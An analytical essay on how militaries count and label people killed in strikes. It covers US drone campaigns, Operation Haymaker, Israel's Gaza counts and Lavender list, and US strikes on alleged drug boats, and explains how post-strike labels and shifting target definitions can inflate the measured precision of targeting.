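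Approval without time to check also shifts blame to the operator. In a chapter on responsibility for civilian deaths that predates the Iran war, Devitt argued that people can be morally blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are free to decide. Devitt still expected the public to punish operators after an incident, and the people who designed and deployed the system to face little accountability.

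Two months before the hearing, three House members from both parties had introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill would require human oversight or approval of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The second requirement is more useful because it requires evidence as well as approval, but its value depends on what counts as a source. An informant who knows the target would qualify, but so might an analyst's report based on the same intercepted calls that the software had already scored.

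## Counting the dead: how labels given after a strike hide errors

Suppose a military kills 100 people in a series of strikes, recognises 35 of them as people on its target list, and never learns who the other 65 were. The strikes' calculated precision, meaning the share of the dead counted as members of the target class, is 100% if analysts record the 65 as militants and 35% if they record them as civilians.

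The true figure lies between the two, and analysts can narrow the range only by learning more about the 65. Otherwise, they can estimate the figure from similar cases. If those suggest that each unidentified man had an 80% chance of being a militant, about 52 were militants and 13 were not, which puts precision at 87%. "Militant" is then the best guess for any one of the 65, but recording all 65 as militants leaves the 13 mistakes out of the total.

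A military may label the people it kills as combatants unless evidence later clears them, so the number of recorded mistakes depends on how often such evidence turns up. Suppose 30 of 100 people killed were civilians and investigators find proof for one in ten of those 30. The military would report 3 civilian deaths and a precision of 97%, when the real figure was 70%. Investigators who can't visit the site may find proof even less often.

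If precision is measured over everyone killed, it also falls when a strike on the right man kills his neighbours. The Israeli army's check on Lavender tested only the accuracy of a list of names, so it did not count these deaths.

### The military-age male rule

Becker and Shane (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* that after the first drone strike of his presidency killed a number of innocent Pakistanis, Obama asked to decide personally on any strike for which the CIA lacked "near certainty" that no civilian would die. But he also accepted the CIA's method of counting civilian deaths, which, according to several officials, in effect treated every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence cleared him after his death.

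The category "military-age male" is loose. Zenko noted in his article on signature strikes that American military doctrine doesn't define it, and that in unsecured parts of Afghanistan soldiers could require a biometric scan from any male between 15 and 70.

Officials defended the rule as simple logic, saying that people found with a senior al-Qaeda figure, or in an area of known terrorist activity, were "probably up to no good". One official said that innocent neighbours don't hitch lifts on trucks taking guns and bombs to the border. That argument is good for people on such a truck but poor for people in a village where a militant lives. By saying "probably", officials also conceded that some of these judgements would be wrong, and the rule left those errors out of the count. It also reversed the legal presumption of civilian status.

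How widely the CIA applied the rule is uncertain. An administration official told ProPublica that the Times was "not wrong" about fighting-age men in a house where the United States knew people were building explosives or plotting an attack. Being in such a house is much stronger evidence than being in a strike zone. ProPublica could not establish whether the method was new or whether it applied to all covert strikes.

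Some version of the rule would help to explain the government's low counts of civilian deaths. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that there had not been a single collateral death in nearly a year. A senior official later told Becker and Shane that the number of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan under Obama was in the "single digits." Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe it. Another official, troubled by the CIA's accounting, said, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

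### "Other militants"

In 2013 reporters at two American news organisations read classified records of the strikes. Landay (2013) reviewed them for the McClatchy newspapers in *Obama’s drone war kills ‘others,’ not just al Qaida leaders*. The CIA killed up to 482 people in the 12 months to September 2011, by the government's estimate. At least 265 of them were not senior al-Qaeda leaders, and the records listed one civilian.

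Two months later, Engel and Windrem (2013), in *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes*, described records of 114 strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan over 14 months from September 2010. Of about 600 people killed, the records listed one as a civilian, the wife or girlfriend of an al-Qaeda leader. About a quarter were listed as "other militants", the label for people whose affiliation the CIA could not determine. The two reports seem to rest partly on the same documents, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence.

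One civilian in 600 deaths would mean a precision of 99.8%. Zenko, in *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative*, thought such a record plausible only under the military-age male rule. The one recorded civilian was a woman, whom the rule would not have covered, so the exception fits his explanation. The records are also vague about how many people died, which is easier to establish than their allegiance. One entry puts the number killed in a strike at "seven to 10".

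Current and former officials told Engel and Windrem that the CIA stopped counting a dead person as a combatant only if a preponderance of the evidence showed that he was a civilian. That standard is easier to meet than explicit proof of innocence, but under either one, a man about whom nobody finds any evidence is still counted as a combatant.

On 17 March 2011 a drone hit a gathering in Pakistan. The CIA recorded 20 to 22 dead, all as "other militants". American officials said the group was heavily armed and behaved like militants linked to al-Qaeda. Villagers and Pakistani officials said it was a jirga, or community meeting, where local people were negotiating with a few militants over mining rights. They said 38 non-combatants died. Both sides agree that some of the people there were militants, but they disagree about whether the rest were.

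In an Associated Press investigation of ten drone attacks, cited by Engel and Windrem, villagers said that about 70% of the dead were militants and the rest were civilians or tribal police. If that share held for the 600 people in the records, the strikes killed about 180 who were not militants, while the CIA listed only one such death. Ten attacks is a small sample, and villagers may have had reasons to shield some of the dead or to exaggerate. But their estimate is compatible with the view of several American officials that signature strikes generally killed combatants.

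### The official denials

In May 2013 the White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force* stated in a footnote that officials did not deem all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. The footnote does not rule out the presumption Becker and Shane had reported, that such men were combatants unless intelligence had cleared them, because that presumption did not cover all of them either. The document also set out standards that agencies would partly adopt over time, so it is weak evidence of how the CIA counted in 2011.

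ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, repeated the footnote and added totals. Between 2009 and 2015 the United States carried out 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, killing 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By these figures, non-combatants made up between 2.4% and 4.7% of the dead. Non-governmental organisations estimated from just over 200 to just over 900 non-combatant deaths.

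ODNI also stated a better default, which was to include in its range for non-combatant deaths people whom the government had too little basis to call combatants. This is hard to reconcile with the records that NBC saw, in which about a quarter of the 600 people killed in 14 months were of unknown affiliation. That is about 150 people, more than the highest figure ODNI gave for non-combatant deaths over seven years. Later reviews may have established who some of them were. The government may also believe that it can recognise a combatant without knowing his group. That would be reasonable for a man filmed firing at American troops, but much less so for one filmed at a meeting.

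According to ODNI, outside organisations count more civilians because they lack the government's video, intercepts and informants, and because militants plant false stories in the local press. One of ODNI's tests for whether someone belonged to an armed group was whether the person did work comparable to that of a country's soldiers. That test could count a cook as a member, although the ICRC's guidance would protect the cook. Part of the gap between 116 and 900 may therefore reflect different definitions of a member, even where both sides agree on what the dead person did.

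### Operation Haymaker

Haymaker was an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of northeastern Afghanistan. According to leaked slides described in The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, its airstrikes killed 219 people between January 2012 and February 2013. The article reports 35 jackpots, meaning deaths of the intended person, but describes this figure as a maximum in one place and a minimum in another.

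One slide covers five months in which US forces carried out 27 airstrikes, labelled 155 people "enemy killed in action", or EKIA, and counted 19 jackpots. The slide doesn't show whether the 155 include the 19.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the slide | 19 jackpots ÷ 27 airstrikes | 70% |
| Intended targets among the dead, if the 155 include them | 19 ÷ 155 | 12% |
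| Intended targets among the dead, if the 155 exclude them | 19 ÷ 174 | 11% |
| Enemies among the dead, by the military's labels | everyone killed | 100% |

The 70% is a share of operations, so a strike that kills the intended man and six others counts the same as one that kills him alone. The Intercept emphasised that almost nine in ten of the dead were not the intended targets, which is true under both readings of the slide. This doesn't mean that nine in ten were civilians, because a Taliban commander's companions may well be his fighters. The published figures contain no evidence of whether the others were fighters or civilians.

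The man who leaked the slides, who had worked on such missions, said analysts labelled the dead "enemy killed in action" (EKIA) unless evidence proved that a person was not a military-age male or not an enemy combatant. He is one anonymous source, but one of the documents supports his account. In late 2012 a drone killed a man whom analysts took to be Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The strike request gave a confidence rating of between 9 and 10 out of 10. The later report recorded one enemy killed while confirmation that he was Munib was still pending.

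Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in an operation the previous day. The announcement may have been a cover story for the drone strike. If the announcement was accurate, the drone had killed someone else, and the military had already recorded that person as an enemy.

Over the same five months, US forces carried out 27 ground raids, which killed two people and captured 61. Thirteen of the captives were the intended targets, a success rate of 48% across the 27 raids. Interrogators could ask the other 48 captives who they were. The measure thus favoured airstrikes, because the people they killed could not contradict their labels.

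### Field reports in Gaza

Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli army's totals of militants killed relied largely on reports from officers in the field. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, quotes an official security source as saying that the army relied "on commanders saying 'I killed five terrorists.'"

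The resulting totals went down as well as up. In August 2024 the army said it had killed 17,000 militants, but two months later it said 14,000 "with high probability". A cumulative death toll can't fall, so the army had either reclassified some of the dead or started counting only the clearer cases. In late 2024 the army's Southern Command also estimated that about 17,000 had been killed, but it had no list of names. One intelligence source called its figures "tall tales". Another, who had accompanied troops, said that if he had believed the brigade, it would have killed "200 percent of Hamas operatives in the area".

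A dead person's label could depend on where soldiers had shot them. Haaretz's *Israel Created ‘Kill Zones’ in Gaza* reported that many of the 9,000 "terrorists" the army had by then counted as killed were civilians who had crossed an invisible line. Later testimony to the same newspaper concerned the Netzarim corridor, a strip of land across Gaza that the army controlled. A soldier quoted by Middle East Eye said that procedure required troops to photograph bodies when possible and send the evidence to intelligence. The army had announced that one division killed more than 200 militants, of whom intelligence confirmed 10 as known Hamas operatives.

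The 5% confirmed as militants is a minimum. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so a photograph of an unknown fighter might match nothing on file. But the testimony gives reasons to doubt that all 200 were militants. According to Misbar, soldiers shot a boy of about 16 whom intelligence then found to be a civilian, and their battalion commander still congratulated them on killing a terrorist. The army dismissed the accusations about Netzarim.

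+972 Magazine reported that a battalion in Rafah killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. The testimony suggests that the battalion applied the label without checking. It doesn't prove that the unarmed people were civilians, because a member of Hamas may be unarmed when soldiers shoot him.

Officers also had a reason to report high numbers. The commander of Unit 8200 shared a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed, which three sources said he presented as a measure of success. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former ombudsman for soldiers' complaints, said officers lied about the dead because killing more people counted as greater success. Dennis Blair, the former American intelligence director, had complained to Becker and Shane that the White House's focus on drone strikes reminded him of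 body counts in Vietnam.

### The database of names

Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate keeps a more careful record, a database of 47,653 Palestinians it considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. According to +972's sources, the names come from documents captured from the groups, which the reporters could not verify. In May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. Intelligence staff attach a specific piece of evidence to each death they consider certain.

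At the time, Gaza's health ministry put the total number of dead at about 53,000. The investigation subtracted the 8,900 and counted the remaining 44,100, or 83%, as civilians. The table shows the same subtraction for other Israeli figures.

| Militants killed | Basis | Share of 53,000 | Share left as civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Names, deaths certain | 14% | 86% |
| 8,900 | Names, deaths certain or probable | 17% | 83% |
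| 17,000 | Southern Command estimate, no names | 32% | 68% |
| 20,000 | Chief of staff's claim, January 2025 | 38% | 62% |

The last two figures date from months earlier, when the death toll was lower, so militants would have made up a somewhat larger share at the time.

Journalists derived the 83% by subtracting the 8,900 deaths in the army's database from the health ministry's total of 53,000. A critic quoted by Israel Hayom (2026) objected that it is therefore not an army figure. The journalists' method counts everyone not named in the database as a civilian, like the 35% version of the thought experiment.

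+972's sources said the database undercounts. It leaves out members whom nobody could identify by name and Gazans who fought without belonging to either group. It also omits Hamas politicians, whom Israel regards as legitimate targets, though the law protects them unless they have a military role. American intelligence estimated that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war, and captured documents may not list the newest recruits. Other errors could make the database's count too high. Captured documents might list men who had left or never had a combat role, and some of the probable deaths may be mistakes. Bodies under the rubble would add to the total death toll, but some of them would be fighters.

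The government's claims could be true only if the undercount were very large. In 2024 Netanyahu said that Israel had killed about one civilian for each militant. If that ratio held for the 53,000 dead, about 26,500 would be militants, and the army would have killed two unnamed fighters for every one it could name. Muhammad Shehada, a Palestinian analyst, told +972 that in December 2024 officials of the two groups had estimated their losses at about 6,500, including political members. The officials had an interest in understating their losses, but their figure is close to the database's.

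At the end of July 2025, the military told +972 and Local Call that counting was complex and drew on many sources, and it did not dispute the findings. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, without offering others. The first reply only described a method, so it is not an admission. But the military had confirmed that the database existed, and the official security source said its count was the only one the army could "commit to" with high certainty.

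The dispute over the total has narrowed since then. *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* (Fabian, January 2026) reports that a senior military official accepted a toll of about 70,000. The army had earlier claimed at least 22,000 militants killed in Gaza, so by its own figures about 69% of the dead were not militants. The official said the breakdown was still under review.

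Six months later, *The Jerusalem Post*'s "IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October" noted that Israel still had not published comprehensive figures. The newspaper compared 420 militants killed since the October 2025 ceasefire with a total of about 1,000 dead. It concluded that probably fewer than half of those killed by the army were civilians, because Hamas had killed some of the 1,000. On these figures, that conclusion requires Hamas to have killed more than 160 people, but the article mentions only "dozens" or more.

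The database also lists enough militants to explain the length of Lavender's list, whose 37,000 names seemed too many to be 90% correct. It records 34,973 members of Hamas and 12,702 of Islamic Jihad. If it is accurate, 90% of Lavender's names, or 33,300, could have been real members, and Lavender would still have missed about 30% of the total. The length of the list therefore can't show that the army's test was wrong.

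### Training on the dead

Counting rules could also damage a model if engineers used the dead as training examples. In an invented example, 2% of residents go back to fetch food or belongings from homes inside a closed military zone, and militants do so no more often than anyone else. The army kills 35 known militants in various places. Its soldiers also shoot 65 unidentified people on such trips and record them as militants.

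About one of the 35 actual militants would have made a trip like this, so 66 of the 100 recorded militants did. A model trained on these records would treat the trips as 33 times as common among militants as among residents, although they are equally common in both groups. It would then raise the score of everyone who had gone home for food. Random labelling mistakes tend to weaken the patterns a model finds, but these mistakes create a false one because people were labelled by where they died.

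Testing would not expose the problem if the test labels came from the same records. The model would flag more people who made such trips, and any whom soldiers killed would be recorded as militants too. Measured precision could rise even as real precision fell. The records would also contain little information about misses, since nobody labels a militant whom the system never flagged and the army never killed.

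No public evidence shows that an army has trained a targeting model on labels it gave people after killing them. The SKYNET team used the phones of known couriers and numbers from intelligence reports. The officer who told Abraham about civilians in Lavender's training data blamed a loose definition and did not mention strike records.

Engineers could hardly have used Southern Command's 17,000 deaths to train a model of this kind, because without names they could not match the dead to phone records. Labels are riskier for people whom a military located through their phones, because it already has the data a model would need. Before the American drone killed the man taken for Munib, analysts had matched his image to signals intelligence linked to Munib. If they were wrong about him, the phone data would still be recorded as an enemy's unless someone corrected it.

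## Class drift: how the meaning of "target" changes

Class drift is a change over time in what the label "target" means. If an army counts only fighters as targets in October and adds the police in November, the earlier listing of a traffic policeman no longer counts as an error, even though his work hasn't changed.

### Other reasons a list changes

A list can also grow or become less accurate while the definition stays the same.

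| What changes | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | An officer lowers it from 85 to 80 | More names, a larger share of them wrong |
| The population or its behaviour | Families flee bombing and change phones, which raises their scores | More names, a larger share of them wrong |
| The facts, but not the record | A fighter goes home for good, but his file still calls him a fighter | Same names, more of them wrong |
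| The definition | The army starts to count police officers as militants | Same names or more, fewer of them counted as wrong |

These changes can happen together. Officers said that in Gaza the threshold was lowered and the definition widened during weeks when bombing was also driving families from their homes.

One way to isolate class drift is to update the facts in an old file and ask an analyst to judge it under both the original rules and today's. If the two judgments differ, the definition has changed. A new threshold would affect whether the person in the file is listed, but not whether the analyst judges him to be a target.

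The third row of the table describes a stale label, and a strike in Iran may be an example. On the first day of the 2026 war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported that it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building was inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. If American target files still showed it as part of the base, the label was about ten years or more out of date. But the images don't show what the files contained, and the school was less than 100 yards from the base, so a missile aimed at the base might instead have missed. Under either explanation,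 the school was hit without anyone having decided that schools were targets.

Checking the building again would have corrected a stale label, but checking a target again doesn't correct class drift, because an analyst who applies the new definition will agree with the list.

### One list, two definitions

The table shows how much a definition can matter. The list length is the number of people Lavender reportedly marked at its peak, and the other figures are invented. The narrow definition covers only fighters, while the wide one adds police officers, ministry staff and rescue workers.

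| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| People in the target class | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Names on the list | 37,000 | 37,000 |
| Correct names | 28,000 | 35,000 |
| Wrong names | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 76% | 95% |
| Members missing from the list | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Miss rate | 7% | 30% |

Precision rises from last month's 76% to 95%, although the names on the list are the same, because 7,000 former mistakes are correct flags under the new definition. The 95% figure is correct for the wide class, but the increase does not show that the software has improved.

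Widening the definition of a target can never lower the measured precision of a fixed list. If the new class contains everyone in the old one, every correct name stays correct, and some wrong names may become correct. Narrowing has the opposite effect, so an army that went back from the wide definition to the narrow one would see its measured precision on the same list fall from 95% to 76%, even though the narrower rule is more careful.

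Widening the definition also raises the miss rate. Under the narrow definition, the search is nearly finished, with 2,000 fighters left to find. Under the wide one, 15,000 people are missing from the list, and a commander who sees that figure may ask for more names. The wider definition therefore makes the list look more accurate but less complete, and both changes can be cited as reasons to use the system more.

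### Why definitions change

Policy decisions leave the clearest evidence, because someone makes them on a particular date and others have to carry them out. For example, the Bush administration moved in 2008 from targeting named leaders to targeting suspicious behaviour, and Israel extended "human target" to junior members after 7 October.

Demand for targets is another plausible cause of class drift, but the evidence for it is thinner. A commander who runs out of names can get more by lowering the threshold or by widening the class. The Israeli officer B. linked the lower threshold to days when targets ran short. He also said that the definition of a Hamas operative changed, but he did not say that anyone changed it to get more targets.

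When a definition uses vague words, its meaning can change without anyone deciding to change it. "Member" is fairly precise, but "affiliate", "associate" and "facilitator" can each cover a man who commands a unit or one who sells it bread. Two analysts can apply the same written rule and produce different lists, and the rule's meaning can shift as staff change or copy one another's decisions. This drift is hard to document because the text of the rule stays the same. The Israeli officer who called Hamas affiliation "a vague boundary" described conditions that allow this drift, but he did not report a change over time.

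### When targets become rare

Experiments suggest that people can also widen a category without noticing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the experimenters cut the share of blue dots from half to 6% for some of the students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they would have rejected at the start. The students for whom the share stayed the same did not change their answers.

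In further studies, the effect appeared even when the experimenters warned participants that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they paid participants to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants narrowed the category instead. The effect also appeared in judgements closer to an intelligence analyst's. As threatening faces became rare in a series of 800, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. People reviewing research proposals for ethical problems rejected more ambiguous proposals once plainly unethical ones became rare.

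Older research found the reverse. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this work. People searched images for a target, and when the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport security staff are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. By this account, an analyst who sees few militants should overlook more of them rather than label too many people as militants.

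Feedback explains much of the difference. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed results from 51 people, who each did the task both with and without being told after every answer whether it was right. As blue dots fell from half of the total to a tenth, people called more of the doubtful dots blue when they got no feedback and fewer when they did. The proposed explanation is that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often and compensate, while people with feedback see that most of their errors are now false alarms and become stricter.

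In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just done the task with feedback did not widen their definition of a target when they then worked without feedback, so they seem to have kept the stricter habit. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar difference between people with and without feedback when the task was to find a letter T among Ls. When targets were rare, the 106 participants with feedback missed more of them, while the 98 without it raised more false alarms.

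Analysts who choose targets probably resemble the group without feedback. They seldom learn that a dead man was not a militant, and an army that records unidentified dead as enemies hides false alarms from them. The experiments suggest that analysts would begin to accept doubtful cases as clear ones die or disappear, but nobody has tested this on analysts. The participants were mostly students and online workers making quick judgements of dots, shapes and faces, while an analyst may have a written standard, a supervisor and days to decide. The effect may also depend on what is being judged. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that earlier studies found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's.

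Lyu and colleagues also found that people remained about as good at telling blue from purple throughout, but the point on the scale at which they said "blue" moved. That sounds more like a change in threshold than in definition, though the two are hard to separate when a category exists only in someone's head. They can move independently only if somebody has written the definition down, which is a practical reason for armies to do so.

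Software doesn't necessarily share the human tendency. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare. When they tested it on data with the same imbalance, it found only 61% of the rare items, though 99% of the items it labelled as rare were correct. Their network is far simpler than a targeting system, but the result fits the paper's general point that models trained to minimise errors favour the larger class. If a system classifies a wider range of people as militants over time, the people who label its training data and set its threshold are a likelier cause than the learning algorithm.

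### From smuggler to "narco-terrorist"

In January 2025 Trump reportedly lowered the certainty that American officials needed about a target's presence and widened the range of people whom commanders could target. The first decision moved the threshold, and the second caused class drift by changing who counted as a target.

The target class then grew to include people whom the United States had previously treated as criminal suspects. Law enforcement agencies used to stop suspected drug boats at sea and arrest the crews. In September 2025 the military began to blow up the boats, and the administration called the people on board "narcoterrorists". The military had killed at least 240 people in more than 70 strikes by 28 October 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people* (2026). An Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner,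 *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), put the total at at least 248 after a strike on 5 December.

Within weeks of the first strike, officials' claims shifted from the identity of the people killed to their connection to a group, and later to the boat itself. Trump said that the first strike had hit "positively identified" members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, according to a CNN report carried by KION. In The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025), Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, says Pentagon officials told her at an October 2025 congressional briefing that they did not need to identify the people on a boat, only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation "or affiliate". After the December 2026 strike, the military said publicly only that intelligence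 had confirmed the vessel's involvement in trafficking.

These are public remarks, not the rules themselves, so the written standard may not have changed. Trump's first statement may have been wrong, since the administration published no evidence for it.

The word "connection" could cover many people. The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties* reports that it could be "as much as three hops away". A hop usually means one link in a chain of contacts. If everyone has 50 contacts and no two people share any, a gang member has 50 people at one hop, 2,500 at two and 125,000 at three. Real contacts overlap, so the true numbers are smaller, but in a fishing town where a gang recruits, three hops might include nearly everyone. The Intercept's article also describes the list of designated groups as secret, so outsiders can't tell which groups the chains start from.

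In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that "our intelligence absolutely confirms who these people are". This seems to contradict what Jacobs heard, and also the seven government officials who told The Intercept that the military did not know exactly whom it was killing. Wilson had also said that every person hit so far in a boat carrying narcotics to the United States was a narcoterrorist. If everyone on a drug boat counts as a narcoterrorist, the military can be sure the label is correct for a cook, a passenger or a gang leader without knowing their names.

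### What boat searches reveal

The Coast Guard's searches offer a rough test of the definition that depends on cargo, because its crews board suspected boats and check what they are carrying. *Coast Guard Did NOT Report 21% Of Suspected Trafficking Boats* (Malashenko, 2025) quotes a letter to Senator Rand Paul with results for September 2024 to early October 2025.

| Where the Coast Guard stopped boats | Boats | No contraband | No apparent federal crime either |
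|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 212 | 41 (19%) | 24 (11%) |
| Caribbean | 69 | 14 (20%) | 11 (16%) |
| Off Venezuela | 14 | 3 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

The figures for Venezuela come from so few boats that the true share without contraband could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 51%. Malashenko corrected social media users who had reversed Paul's version of the statistic and claimed that only 21% of these boats carried drugs. An earlier annual report gives a somewhat higher rate of empty searches. *Is Rand Paul right that a quarter of Coast Guard searches* (Putterman, 2025) reports that the Coast Guard disrupted drug runs in 91 of 125 interdictions, or 73%, in the year to September 2024. Three years before, the rate was 59%.

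If the boats that the military destroyed were like the 212 in the letter, about 14 of 70 would have had no contraband on board. But the two groups may differ. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told Putterman that the people deciding on strikes may demand far more certainty than a boarding team does. He also pointed out that some crews throw their cargo overboard before the Coast Guard reaches them, so a boat found empty may still have been smuggling.

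Bayes' theorem gives a rough estimate of how much better the military's intelligence would need to be. In the Coast Guard's letter, 171 boats had contraband and 41 did not, so the odds that a suspected boat was carrying it were about 4 to 1. To be 95% sure, an officer needs odds of 19 to 1, which requires further evidence that is about 4.6 times as likely to turn up for a drug boat as for an innocent one. To be 99% sure, he needs evidence that is about 24 times as likely. An intercepted call about the cargo could easily be that strong, but travel along a known smuggling route could not, because the Coast Guard probably used it to pick out the 212 boats. The military has cited both intelligence and known routes, but hasn't published the intelligence. It may have sources to protect, but Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat on the House intelligence committee, told The Intercept that Congress was ready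 to receive the proof.

These results concern only the cargo. The public evidence on whether the dead belonged to cartels is mostly about how poor they were. Fortune (2025) reports that the Associated Press identified four of the dead in a region of Venezuela from which some of the boats had left. Residents and relatives said that the men killed were mostly labourers or fishermen earning $500 a trip. Relatives have reason to play down a man's crimes, but law enforcement officials gave a similar description of the smugglers whom the Coast Guard catches. A man who smuggles cocaine for $500 may not belong to a cartel, in which case he would be a correct target under a definition based on cargo but a mistaken one under a definition based on membership.

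The government also uses a milder label for the same kind of people. Between September and November 2025 the military destroyed 22 boats and killed 83 people, while the Coast Guard stopped 38 suspected drug boats. New York Times reporting quoted in *Even as U.S. Blows Up Boats, Coast Guard Captures Others at Sea* (Chuck Hill's CG Blog, 2026) found that officials mostly sent home the people captured on these routes. In February 2025 the attorney general had told prosecutors to stop bringing most charges against low-level offenders. An agent contrasted people "so dangerous and so horrible" that the government kills them with people it considers "so minor" that it deports them. The government could treat a boatman as a combatant or a petty offender depending on which American vessel or aircraft found him.

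Capturing people also makes it possible to check whether they were labeled correctly in a way that a strike does not. Two people survived one of the attacks, and Raw Story, citing a CNN interview, reports that Jacobs linked the administration's inability to hold or try them to its admission that it did not know who was on the boats. Waiting to board need not endanger the attackers either. The Coast Guard used no lethal force against any of the 212 boats, though it fired warning shots or disabled vessels 105 times.

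### The legal argument

In a memo to Congress in autumn 2025, the Pentagon argued that the United States was in an "armed conflict" with the cartels and that the president had determined their smugglers to be "unlawful combatants". CNN (via KION) reported that the memo relied heavily on an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal interpretations bind the rest of the executive branch. A Justice Department spokesperson told The Intercept (2025) that the strikes were "consistent with the laws of armed conflict" and that personnel could not be prosecuted for following lawful orders.

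The argument holds only if an armed conflict exists and the crews are people whom an attacker may kill in one. Critics reject both claims. WOLA, a human rights group that works on Latin America, argues that the United States is not at war with criminal gangs, so peacetime law applies and the strikes are murder and extrajudicial execution. Harrison, the former Pentagon lawyer who criticised Israel's allowances for civilian deaths, objected that the government could make the same claim about a drug-trafficking group of any size. Several serving and former military lawyers told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the strikes do not appear lawful.

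The second part would be hard to defend even if the cartels were at war with the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel later wrote, in a memo on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that civilians can lose their protection by "assisting in war-sustaining activities". Just Security objected that the office cited nothing to support this. The claim also conflicts with the ICRC's guidance, under which people who finance a war or supply its economy remain civilians. The United States has long claimed a right to attack industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, but that doctrine is about objects. It might cover destroying a boat full of cocaine with no one aboard, but killing the crew treats them as targets, which Melzer would not do even to a civilian driving ammunition from a factory to a port.

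The government has a better argument for targeting people who take a cartel's orders all year round. Under the American test of functional membership, a full-time cartel boatman might be a lawful target if the cartel were a hostile armed group and a war existed. A fisherman hired for one trip is much harder to fit into that class. An attacker who doesn't know who is on the boat can't tell the two apart, and the presumption of civilian status is meant for this kind of doubt.

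One strike raises the question of when a person stops belonging to the target class. On 2 September 2025 the military hit the first boat, then attacked it again and killed two survivors. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, watched the video and told PBS that it showed an attack on "shipwrecked sailors". The law of war protects the shipwrecked whichever side they fought on, so the two men should have stopped being targets even if the rest of the government's theory were right. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that he had seen no survivors through the fire and smoke, and that the admiral in charge had made the right call.

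### Open and unacknowledged widening

Some apparent changes in the definition of a target are changes in the facts. If an armed group starts using ambulance drivers to carry detonators to ambushes, the drivers who do so become targets under the existing rule, because they now take a direct part in hostilities. An army can add those drivers to its list without changing its definition.

An army may also attack fewer people than the law allows and later decide to attack more. By the IDF's account of the law, it did this when it decided to target junior Hamas members. Commanders may make such choices if they take account of the consequences. Under the cost rule, widening the class to include junior members requires a higher threshold, but reports from Gaza describe a lower one.

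No commander has the authority to widen the legal limit, and announcing a change does not make it lawful, but other people can challenge a decision made openly. Because Trump said publicly that he was attacking traffickers, members of Congress could question officials about it, and Ecuadorian fishermen who survived an attack and relatives of two dead Trinidadians could sue. WOLA dates the Justice Department's memo on the strikes to 5 September 2025, three days after the first one, although lawyers may have given advice orally before then. Ten months later the memo was still secret, so the public knew that the class had widened but not how far. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights were arguing in court that the government had adopted the memo as working law (ACLU 2026, a letter from the two groups).

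Gilbert, one of Levari's co-authors, told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that widening a category sometimes makes sense, and gave the example of an emergency room doctor. On a quiet night, the doctor can reasonably give immediate treatment to a broken arm that would have to wait on a busy night, because "urgent" compares patients with one another. Levari and colleagues contrast such categories with crimes, since a police officer should not start counting jaywalking as assault when violence falls. "Lawful target" is a category like assault, because whether an army may kill a policeman doesn't depend on how many fighters are left.

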